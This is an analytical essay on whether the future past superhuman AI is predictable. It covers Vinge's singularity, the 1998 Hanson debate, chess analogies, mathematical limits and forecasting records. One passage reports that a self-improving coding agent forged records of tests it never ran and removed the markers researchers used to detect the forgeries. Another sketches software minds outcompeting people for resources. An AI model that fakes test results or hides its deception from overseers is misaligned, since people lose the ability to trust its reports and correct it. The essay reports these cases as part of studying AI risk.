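In 1998 the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the singularity "the Spike", reported that the futures researcher Anders Sandberg had separated three versions of it. The first was the transcension, in which people change themselves into something completely different and unknowable. The second was the inflexion point, where an S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off. The third was the prediction horizon, the date after which people can't predict or understand much because the world has become too strange. Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous because it encouraged people to end discussions by declaring that nothing could be predicted, and it made many of them feel helpless.

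A model can break down while the future stays fairly easy to predict, as the inflexion point of an S-curve illustrates. Suppose that progress follows a standard S-curve and a forecaster fits an exponential to its earliest stage. When progress has reached 10% of its ceiling, the forecast is about 11% too high. At the inflexion point, halfway up, it is twice the true figure, and at 90% of the ceiling it is ten times the true figure. By then, a forecaster who has noticed the slowdown can predict the rest of the curve more accurately than before, because little growth remains. This kind of breakdown also means slower progress, whereas most people use "singularity" to mean faster progress.

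Sandberg's prediction horizon still depends on a forecaster. Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators to whom Vinge replied, preferred the term "concept horizon" because it implies an observer. He pointed out that every forecast is someone's estimate of particular quantities for some time ahead. Different people can lose track at different points, so the horizon has no fixed position. Chislenko thought most people had already lost track, since nobody had a good model of how technology and society were changing together. Published forecasts of population or oil prices could be fairly accurate and still miss what mattered most.

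The blog post *The event horizon is near* proposes calling Kurzweil's singularity an event horizon because, to someone falling in, the horizon always appears to be further down. This describes a prediction horizon well. Someone who can forecast ten years ahead in 2026 may still be able to forecast ten years ahead in 2030. In that case the horizon has moved, and the forecaster has never crossed it. A black hole's event horizon is the same surface for everyone and does not retreat like this, so a traveller who falls in does cross it.

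Hutter extended the difference between observers by asking what people outside an intelligence explosion and minds inside it would each see. He imagined a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. In one case, which he called an inward explosion, these minds turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. People outside can record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Eventually their recorders are also too slow, and they can measure only rough physical properties. The software society might look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. Hutter compared the outsiders' view to watching a black hole from a safe distance.

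In an outward explosion, the software minds take over more and more matter to build computers. People outside then have to compete with them for resources, and probably lose. They might flee for a time, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape. No horizon shields them from what they cannot predict, so they are more like people near an exposed singularity. An inward explosion fits the idea of an event horizon fairly well, since very little of what happens inside affects those outside. Most worries about AI concern something closer to the outward case, in which the machines act on the same world as everyone else.

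Hutter thought an explosion might not feel like one to the software minds inside it. If they and their surroundings sped up equally, their own lives would seem normal, and only the outside world would appear to slow down. He noted that the reverse happens at a black hole, where outsiders see the falling traveller slow down. If computing speed became infinite by some date, the minds could live through an endless future before then. Faster computers alone would not make any of them more intelligent, so they might never notice an intelligence explosion, even while people outside found them impossible to follow. Hutter called these cases caricatures, because a real society would contain minds of many speeds and abilities.

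### Testing the senses on Altman's sentence

Altman wrote in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His forecasts for the 2030s rule out strong unpredictability. He also thought that 2026 would probably bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Near the end of the piece he wrote that "most of the path in front of us is now lit", which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's opaque wall.

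A milder reading, in which the event horizon is a limit on prediction, doesn't fit the sentence much better. Altman found the discoveries of 2035 hard to imagine, but that puts the limit of his foresight about ten years ahead of him, not behind him. Reading it as a point where models break down fits even less well, because he described progress as one smooth curve. In July 2026 he said that people were now "in the singularity", which is the centre of a black hole rather than its edge. To a physicist, that would mean that the theory had failed and the traveller's path had ended, but nothing in Altman's gradual account of progress suggests either.

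The word "past" fits a point of no return more naturally. But Altman also recommended solving the alignment problem first, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. This advice would be useless if human decisions could no longer affect the outcome. He might have meant only that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, and that people can still influence its effects. He believed that the least likely part of the work was already done, and that AI's economic value was driving ever more construction of the infrastructure it runs on. Both are reasons to expect AI development to continue, but they don't show that nobody could stop it.

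The best evidence for irreversibility would be if the governments and companies that control most advanced chips tried hard to stop AI development and failed. A pause by one company while its rivals carried on would show much less. If a broad halt held for several years, the narrower claim would be false, even if development later resumed. Fast progress is not evidence either way, because a project can move quickly and still be possible to stop.

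*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, took the event horizon to be the point "at which AI begins to improve itself". This reading fits both halves of Altman's sentence and his remark about a larval form of self-improvement. It also changes what the phrase means, because people can start a feedback loop, measure it and switch it off, so its start need not be irreversible or hard to see past.

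Kahn thought new research might prove Altman right. His main example was the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI coding agent built by the computer scientist Jeff Clune and a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The agent studied logs of its own performance on a coding test, proposed one change to its own code, made the change and took the test again. The researchers kept every version that could still attempt the test, including some that scored worse than the versions they came from, so that the search would not get stuck. After 80 generations, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on one benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another.

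The experiment shows that a program can improve its own code over many rounds, but the agent was rewriting the software around a language model, not training a better model. The improvements still worked when the researchers replaced the model with a different one. The agent also sometimes forged records of tests it had not run. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the forgeries. They could see the deception because they had a record of every code change, which the agent could not alter. At this stage, self-improvement had begun in a limited sense, and the people running it had not lost control.

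A measured rise in the pace of AI research that people could trace to AI would be stronger evidence for Kahn's reading. METR later found such a rise at Anthropic, where the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. But METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the month Altman published his post, so it already contains any effect AI was having then. The finding supports the claim that a loop was running at Anthropic by late 2026, but it doesn't show whether one had started when Altman, at OpenAI, wrote that it had. To settle that, OpenAI would have to publish records from early 2025 showing how much of its research progress came from AI.

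## The argument that nothing can be predicted past superhuman intelligence

Yudkowsky stated the case for strong unpredictability in three sentences in 2007, with Deep Blue as the example. Those sentences contain several separate assumptions. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. Minds much smarter than ours will steer events.
2. To predict what a mind will do, one must be at least as smart as that mind.
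3. So we cannot predict what those minds will do.
4. If we cannot predict what they will do, we cannot predict what will result.
5. Therefore we can know nothing about the future after they arrive.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that conversations about the singularity usually covered too many topics to examine any of them properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks that September, anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but these commentators objected most often to his claim that the world would be unknowable once superhuman minds existed.

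### Whether superhuman minds would steer everything

In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes Vinge's version of the opening premise. Vinge wrote that once there are creatures smarter than people, "The world will be driven by those other intelligences."

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 exchange, thought this highly questionable. He used "dominant AI" for a system that seizes control of every area where people think their own dominance matters. He argued that great intelligence need not lead to such control, and pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. People and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. A superhuman AI might likewise occupy some niche that people hardly use. People would then remain in charge of the rest of life and be about as predictable as they are now.

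Vinge found this plausible. He suggested that people might mistake a superhuman mind for a force of nature, and that such a mind might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where it could move data faster. But he added that there might still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains".

For people to stay in charge, every superhuman AI has to leave them alone, or something has to restrain the ones that don't. An AI could also transform people's lives without competing with them for anything they want. People have never competed with soil bacteria for living space, but antibiotics have changed which bacteria survive.

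Other commentators doubted that superhuman minds could steer events so completely. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that nothing works perfectly, and that anyone who raced ahead would still need protection from the outraged majority left behind. Vinge replied that those who raced ahead would soon have their own infrastructure. More's point about slow people, institutions and machinery also applies here. Superhuman minds could still have a great deal of influence without controlling everything. Where people, institutions or the laws of physics still determine what happens, forecasters can keep using their current methods.

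### Goldfish, butterflies and people

The claim that only an equally smart mind can predict another gets much of its appeal from comparisons with animals. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He thought that people would be in much the same position with superhuman minds.

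Hanson had objected in 1998 that this treats intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand another that is well above it. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought. People have language and logic, so they can express a very wide range of claims and, given enough time, work through a very wide range of computations. He thought that a mind with these abilities could learn a lot about more capable minds, especially with the help of computer science and neuroscience. Some very limited computer programs could already take in almost anything that people explained to them in enough detail. Groups also understand things that none of their members do, so humanity can understand more than any one person can.

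In an essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly gives another reason to doubt that intelligence is a single ladder. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which no person could do, though it is less intelligent in other ways. If intelligence consists of many separate abilities, "at least as smart" has no single meaning. Someone might predict an AI quite well in one field and very poorly in another.

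Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still favoured the strong claim intuitively, but a tamer picture had become more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. Most of a human mind's activity is unconscious, and the same could be true of a superhuman mind. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person's but have extraordinarily good intuition, because countless lesser processes would be sorting information for it.

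Such a creature would be easier to imagine than Vinge's earlier superhumans, but not necessarily easier to predict. It might reach its final decisions by ordinary reasoning from information that nobody else could gather or understand. Similarly, an outsider may find the way the head of a large company thinks familiar and still be unable to guess her decisions without seeing the reports on her desk.

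Hanson's reply is about understanding, whereas the argument is about prediction. A student can follow a proof that she could never have found. Similarly, people might understand a superhuman AI's plan once the AI had explained it, even if they could not have predicted it.

Prediction is also possible without understanding. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the 1998 discussion, gave the example of insects. A butterfly doesn't know what people are, but it avoids large animals, including people who would try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. The instincts of these insects work as crude models of the few things about people that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might predict simple facts about superhuman minds in the same way, without coming close to understanding their thoughts. However, insects developed their instincts over many generations, as those with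 the wrong ones died, and people would have to get their crude model right much sooner.

The roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge in 1982 that the change would look smooth to anyone who took part in it, and that he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge agreed that if people became smarter along with the machines, his claims about unintelligibility might be moot. That would help people who live through the change, but a forecaster in 2026 still has to predict it with present human intelligence.

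Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example is a better argument for the premise than the goldfish. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, explains that anyone who could predict the program's moves could play them. This is hard to dispute, but it applies only to exact predictions. If a novice could guess the engine's move correctly nine times out of ten, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row would be only about 1.5%. The novice would depart from the engine's play in nearly every game, and one bad move can be enough to lose. A person can therefore predict a player's moves far better than chance and still be a much weaker player.

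Superior intelligence is one of several causes of unpredictability. World-class players can't reliably predict the moves of equally strong opponents. Arbital adds that a program can surprise people even when it is less competent than they are, because it may search possibilities that they have trouble handling.

### Predicting the result without the moves

A novice playing a modern chess engine cannot predict its next move but can be almost certain who will win. By the formula behind chess ratings, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should score about one point for every 100,000 the opponent scores. The gap in skill that makes the engine's moves hard to predict also makes the result easy to predict. In chess, at least, people can predict the outcome without being able to predict a player's moves.

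Yudkowsky developed this reply to the strong claim in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagined the world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would have predicted the same move from either of them, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov was the better player therefore didn't affect which moves he predicted, but it did lead him to expect that the final position would be a win for Kasparov.

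In his other example, a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can't tell which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. For this he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives and plans well enough, and knows the city. He does not calculate forward from the present, as an astronomer does to forecast an eclipse, or even have to know where the trip began.

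An essay from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, describes how people's explanations of chess programs' moves have changed as the programs have improved. People used to explain a move by the program's character, for instance by saying that it liked moving its queen. With the best programs, a person without computer help can only say that the program chose the move because it leads to a win. The essay applies this to AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go.

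Events in late 2026 gave a chance to test this kind of forecast outside games. On 27 November, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would be "astonishing" luck if every current cryptographic system survived the new AI mathematicians unscathed, though he did not know which systems would fail or how. Eight days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The test was imperfect because Aaronson already had specific information that the laboratories were about to release a major result in the field, one that did not endanger any system in use.

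The passenger's method fails if he does not know where the driver wants to go. In one variant of chess, the winner is the first player to lose all their pieces. Suppose the novice knows the engine is superb but not whether it is playing ordinary chess or trying to lose. The novice then cannot use the engine's skill to predict whether it will win or lose the ordinary game. If anything, skill makes the uncertainty worse, because a strong player will push the game firmly towards a win or a loss, whereas a weak one would often fail to get the result it wanted.

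This knowledge may well be missing for a superhuman AI. Its developers may have trained it to behave well without being able to check what it is aiming for. It may also pursue different aims in different situations, so that there is no single aim to know. If several such AIs have conflicting aims, knowing all of those aims would not be enough to predict which AI will prevail, just as knowing that two equally matched players both want to win is not enough to predict the winner.

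*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes an argument from Arbital that some predictions remain possible. Someone who found a giant alien machine might not know what it was for, but might still recognise that its pipes were metal so that they would keep their shape, and its cables superconducting so that they would carry electricity efficiently. Similarly, nearly every large project needs energy and materials, so people can predict that a capable AI will probably try to acquire them. Such predictions are useful, but they concern the AI's means rather than its goals, since an AI that cures diseases and one that builds weapons might both begin by buying power stations.

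Someone who knows only that an AI will achieve its goal may know very little about the side effects for everyone else. Chess has three possible results, and sacrificing a bishop harms nobody outside the game. But a passenger who wants to reach the airport would also mind if the driver ran over a cyclist on the way. Yampolskiy similarly writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, most of them unsafe.

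### What even a superintelligence could not do

Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" should mean. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think he very likely would. In Nielsen's sense, predicting something means giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. The future would be strongly unpredictable only if nobody could justify doing so.

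No single meaning of "predict" makes the argument's premise true and also supports its conclusion that the future is closed. If predicting a mind means naming its every act, one probably does have to be as smart as that mind, but it follows only that people will fail to foresee some acts exactly. If predicting means doing better than a guess, the conclusion would be much more interesting, but Finney's butterflies show that one can do this without being as smart as the mind.

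Nielsen suggested beginning with what physics and mathematics rule out. Under special relativity, if signals could travel faster than light, people could send messages into the past. Nobody has seen any sign of that, so a superintelligence very probably can't send signals faster than light. In 1982, researchers proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. The theory had implied this limit on future technology for decades before anyone noticed it.

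Nielsen's example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit given only a compressed description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen complained that they had settled almost none of the other important questions about which problems computers can solve quickly. He thought people would learn something from each answer about the limits on even a dominant AI.

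In November 2026 people learned that AI had proved another such limit, this one concerning the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies them together, and adds up the products for every possible way of picking. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The better-known determinant is calculated the same way, except that some of the products are subtracted, giving *ad* − *bc*.

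The determinant is quick to calculate even for large tables, but the permanent of a table with just 20 rows is a sum of more than two quintillion products. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no arrangement of additions and multiplications would make the permanent quick to calculate. Formally, the conjecture is that two classes of formulas, VP and VNP, are different.

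Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the arithmetic circuit size that each proof shows is necessary for a table with *n* rows. For Anthropic's proof, it is at least exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)), where *c* is some positive constant. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals *n* raised to the power *c*(log *n*)^(1/3). This power keeps rising as the table grows, so the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*¹⁰⁰.

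The power rises very slowly, however, and doubles only when *n* goes from 10 to 100 million. The proofs therefore don't rule out a method fast enough for every table anyone would want to use. The best known method takes about 2^*n* steps, far more than either proof requires.

| Limit | What it rests on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No signal travels faster than light | Relativity, and no sign of messages from the future | Travel at nearly the speed of light |
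| No machine can copy an unknown quantum state | Quantum mechanics | Copying ordinary data, including software minds |
| No ordinary computer solves Succinct Circuit Value efficiently | Mathematical proof | Quick answers in easy cases |
| No small arithmetic circuit calculates the permanent of a large table | Mathematical proof | Approximations, and methods that are not limited to adding and multiplying |

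Ordinary computers can manipulate strings of ones and zeros in any way, so they may have shortcuts that arithmetic circuits lack. It remains an open question whether P equals NP, which roughly means that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Varun Kanade, a researcher at Oxford, thinks resolving the question will take new mathematical methods.

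Vinge had already qualified his position because of limits like these. He recalled once suggesting, perhaps through a fictional character, that after the singularity people could attain any goal if they could state it and objectively measure success. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that were unattainable. A small arithmetic circuit for the permanent of any large table is now another. Anyone could state this goal and check a proposed solution, but no mind, however intelligent, will achieve it.

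Someone in the tenth century would have been badly wrong about what people in the twentieth could do, and Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's question of why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe. This is a fair objection to limits that come from physics, since a better theory might replace relativity, but it does not apply to mathematical proofs. The results least likely to be revised, however, are also the least relevant to what most people want to know. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions after dominant AI, and noted that forecasters predict these poorly even today.

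### Two predictions from Bostrom

In his comment in the 1998 exchange, Bostrom ruled some things out and also made two positive predictions, which would not be possible if strong unpredictability held. He predicted that a superintelligence would begin to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also predicted that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

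The prediction about space assumes that more matter and energy help with almost any goal. The sphere still grows if only one superintelligence expands, unless the others stop it. The prediction could fail if the first superintelligence had only a small, local goal, or if its makers forbade it to leave and it obeyed.

Astronomy partly tests Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space. Our galaxy is more than ten billion years old and about 100,000 light years across, so colonisers moving at half the speed of light could cross it in about 200,000 years. If superintelligences arose often and nearly always spread, one would probably have reached us by now, but nobody has seen any sign of them. Vinge had suggested that such civilisations might be too strange for people to interact with, but Bostrom rejected that idea. The lack of any sign is slight evidence against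 Bostrom's prediction, but it doesn't refute it, because the prediction is about what a superintelligence would do if one existed, and nobody knows how rare they are.

The prediction about competing agents resembles one that economists make about firms. They can forecast that most firms will use less of a fuel when its price rises, without knowing what any manager is thinking, because a firm that ignores prices tends to lose money to firms that don't. The same pressure could act on superhuman agents, provided that they are separate, that they compete for something scarce, and that none is strong enough to take it by force. The first condition may not hold, since Bostrom suspected that there might be only one such agent.

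Vinge's own picture of life after the singularity makes it less likely that superhuman minds would be separate. In a 1996 essay, he compared them to bacteria, which exchange genes across very different types, so that even the losers contribute to later solutions. Billions of linked minds might merge to work on a hard problem, then split into smaller minds again. Competition between minds with shared knowledge and no lasting boundaries might look little like a market. An economist could still expect such a system to save scarce energy, but would not know what to treat as a buyer or a seller.

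Both predictions are conditional and could turn out to be wrong, but they still count against strong unpredictability, which implies that no one could have any reason to believe them. Bostrom also thought that strong unpredictability would undermine any reason to try to influence the outcome. He sketched a "track hypothesis", in which the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence largely determine where the world ends up.

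### How much Popper and Yampolskiy prove

The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument for unpredictability that does not depend on superhuman minds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who could say today exactly what a scientist will discover tomorrow would already know it. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

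Popper was mainly attacking the idea that history follows laws that let people forecast its course. He explicitly allowed for other social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. His argument also applies much more to the detailed content of new knowledge than to its existence. A novelist, for example, can predict that she will finish her book before she has worked out the plot.

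Forecasters could have predicted the theorem about the permanent, but not the methods used to prove it. Valiant stated the result in 1979, and many computer scientists had long believed it, but nobody knew how to prove it. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, had earlier been excited by an AI result showing that the permanent needs circuits only slightly larger than *n*², and the proofs in November went far beyond that. According to 张, Tom Gur of Cambridge said they went well beyond mathematicians' existing techniques. The new methods may have uses that nobody foresaw.

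If Popper is right, the limitation he described has applied for as long as people have been making discoveries, so it gives no reason to expect prediction to suddenly become impossible when machines become smarter than people. A superhuman AI might make discoveries faster, and forecasts would then go out of date sooner, but that is a difference of degree.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a formal proof about superintelligence specifically. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

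The proof generalises the point about Deep Blue and has the same limit. It shows at most that no person can predict *every* decision correctly. People can still predict many decisions, such as that a superintelligence trying to pass an arithmetic test will answer four when asked for two plus two. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that better-than-random statistical predictions remain possible. He also writes that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between.

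Yampolskiy supports the proof with results from computer science. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they have designed to make such proofs easy. Stephen Wolfram has argued that the only way to find out what some simple programs will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that a simpler model could sometimes reproduce the large-scale behaviour even when there was no shortcut for the detailed calculation.

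Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible, though people can still make AI safer. The conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the proof. A safety guarantee could show that a system will never do certain things without predicting everything it will do, just as an engineer can show that a lift will not move with its doors open without knowing which floors people will choose. Whether anyone could give such a guarantee for a superintelligence is a separate and very difficult question. Yampolskiy also accepts that some things about very intelligent agents are predictable. Near the end of the paper, he predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue the same intermediate goals, and that these may reduce to a drive to become as intelligent as possible.

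### Vinge's retreat

Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken what he called the fog of possibilities, but he saw no sharp horizon in it. Like Sandberg, he thought that calling the future "unknowable" stopped people from thinking about it. Some of Vinge's fans scolded people who kept trying, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge did not quite do so, but he replied that he liked speculating about superhuman minds himself. He added that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if take-off was slow.

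He also restated his position as two claims. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technology kept progressing for another few years. The second was that, once it existed, it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He called this the mild form of his claim and thought it was still very credible, but admitted that his intuition went further.

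The mild form is compatible with nearly everything Vinge's critics had said. Progress can become harder to understand even if Nielsen's limits hold, Bostrom's colonisers set out and the chess engine wins. On 16 September 1998 Hanson gave up, with the words "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to examine, but now concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

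His complaint fairly describes how the debate ended, but the mild claim can be tested. If it is right, people will find it harder to follow what superhuman minds achieve. In November 2026 a computer could confirm Anthropic's proof that VP differs from VNP before any mathematician had worked through all of it by hand. If mathematicians soon absorb the ideas and teach them to students, that will support Hanson's view that people can understand what smarter minds discover. If the machines' proofs accumulate for years and people can use the results without being able to explain why they are true, Vinge's milder claim will look right, at least for mathematics.

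Hanson most wanted to argue about timing. He thought most people would accept that their descendants might become very hard to imagine over the next billion years. But Vinge expected superhuman AI within a few decades, and a change of that size within a few years of its arrival. Hanson wanted an argument for that speed and complained that Vinge was not willing to defend one.

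## How take-off speed changes the distance at which forecasts fail

Hanson wanted Vinge to defend his claim about the speed of take-off. That speed also affects how far ahead anyone can forecast. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett described the event horizon as the point after which current models of progress break down, and called this "essentially the opposite definition of continuous takeoff". Taken at face value, the remark suggests that a gradual take-off has no horizon and that an abrupt one always comes as a surprise.

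For a single measure of AI progress, the remark is true almost by definition, because a take-off stops being continuous where extrapolation stops working. But extrapolation is only one way to forecast. People can sometimes use theory to predict a break in a trend, and they can extrapolate a trend correctly without knowing what it will lead to.

### Four combinations of speed and foresight

The number of transistors on a chip grew gradually and predictably. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, forecast that it would double about every two years. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and doubling that number every two years gives about 53 million by late 2000. The Pentium 4, launched that November, had 42 million, so the forecast was off by less than one doubling after 25 years.

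People found new uses for chips gradually, but those uses were hard to predict. Nobody could have predicted social networks or online fraud from Moore's law, however accurate it was. Vinge came to allow for a take-off that is also gradual and hard to predict. His notes for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* include a soft take-off that lasts years and whose start and end people might dispute. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* calls what comes after the singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances.

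The atomic bomb brought a sudden jump in explosive power, but at least the people building it foresaw the jump. The largest bombs before July 1945 had the force of several tons of TNT, and the first nuclear test had the force of more than 20,000 tons. No trend in explosives pointed to such a jump, but the physicists had calculated from nuclear theory that one was possible. They bet on the size of the blast, with guesses from zero to 45,000 tons, and the winner guessed 18,000. Barnett notes that even if people correctly forecast rapid AI progress, social pressure might keep them from acting on the forecast until it was too late.

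The discovery of high-temperature superconductors was abrupt and unforeseen. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Between 1911 and 1973, researchers raised the record working temperature from 4 to 23 degrees above absolute zero, then progress stalled. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich found a ceramic that worked at about 35 degrees, and early the next year other researchers reached 93. In 1993 Vinge expected the singularity to begin in much the same way. He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might say they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

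Barnett's contrast fits the transistor count and the superconductors but does not cover the other two cases. It applies to a model breakdown, because both of his definitions concern a break in the trend, but not to a prediction horizon, which depends on everything the forecaster knows.

### A horizon counted in doublings

A prediction horizon can be a length of time or an amount of change. For daily weather it is mostly a length of time, since forecasts more than about two weeks ahead do little better than the seasonal average. For AI it may be closer to an amount of change.

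Suppose that forecasters can predict the next three doublings of AI capability, an eightfold gain, but can only guess at anything later. Their forecasts reach three years ahead if each doubling takes a year, but only three months ahead if each takes a month. A faster take-off therefore gives them less warning, even if they know just as much about AI.

Under this assumption, the horizon moves with the forecaster, as Chislenko's did, but gets closer in calendar time as progress speeds up. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the first three take 12, 6 and 3 months. Forecasters who can see three doublings ahead therefore start with a view of 21 months. After one doubling they can see ten and a half months ahead, and after two, just over five.

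The formula reaches infinity after 24 months, and at every stage the forecasters can forecast seven eighths of the remaining time. At the start, only the last three months are beyond their forecasts, but those months contain every doubling after the third.

Vinge described a similar contraction in 1993. He recalled that when he began writing, it was easy to think of ideas that would take decades to enter the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. He added that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

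The length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, had historically doubled about every 210 days, then about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that by April 2026 Kokotajlo put the doubling time at four months. Three doublings would have taken 21 months at the historical rate, 18 at the 2024 rate, 13 at the 2025 rate and 12 at Kokotajlo's. The range of a forecaster who could forecast three doublings ahead would therefore have shrunk by nearly half, from 21 months to 12, without the forecaster becoming any less skilled.

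The assumption could fail in several ways. For example, AI development may reach a stage that no past data describe, such as the point at which AI takes over AI research completely. Suppose this stage is five doublings away and nobody can see past it. Forecasters can see three doublings ahead today, and they still can after two more. After that, their view shrinks to two doublings, then one, then none. This kind of horizon is a wall, which stays at a fixed level of capability as forecasters approach it.

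Errors about acceleration also grow with distance. A forecaster might expect each doubling to take 90% as long as the last when the true figure is 80%. If the first takes 12 months, the forecaster will expect three doublings to take about 32 months and ten to take about six and a half years. They will actually take about 29 months and four and a half years, so the error grows from about three months to about two years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise argues that small changes in acceleration in recent forecasts can greatly change the date on which something happens.

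A faster take-off could also let forecasters predict more doublings ahead. Wars, elections and delays in building factories surprise forecasters at a certain rate per year rather than per doubling. If eight doublings happen within a year, such events have less time to interfere with any one of them. AI systems might also become good enough at forecasting to extend the range of reliable forecasts.

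### How far ahead forecasts have held

Vinge's forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 is one of the oldest still open. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. Such intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and as of December 2026 four years of the window remained. But the window is 25 years wide, and Vinge made a bolder prediction in his abstract than in his text. He wrote there that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023.

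He also described what people should expect to see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Machines might become very powerful, but nothing would "wake up". In fact, computing power kept growing. But one successful forecast at this range is weak evidence of skill, since Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 with similar confidence.

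Three-year forecasts have done badly where AI advanced fastest. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. One question was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 2.3% and the AI experts 8.6%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

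The same institute later set up a standing panel on AI. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined it in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own from the panel, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
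| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

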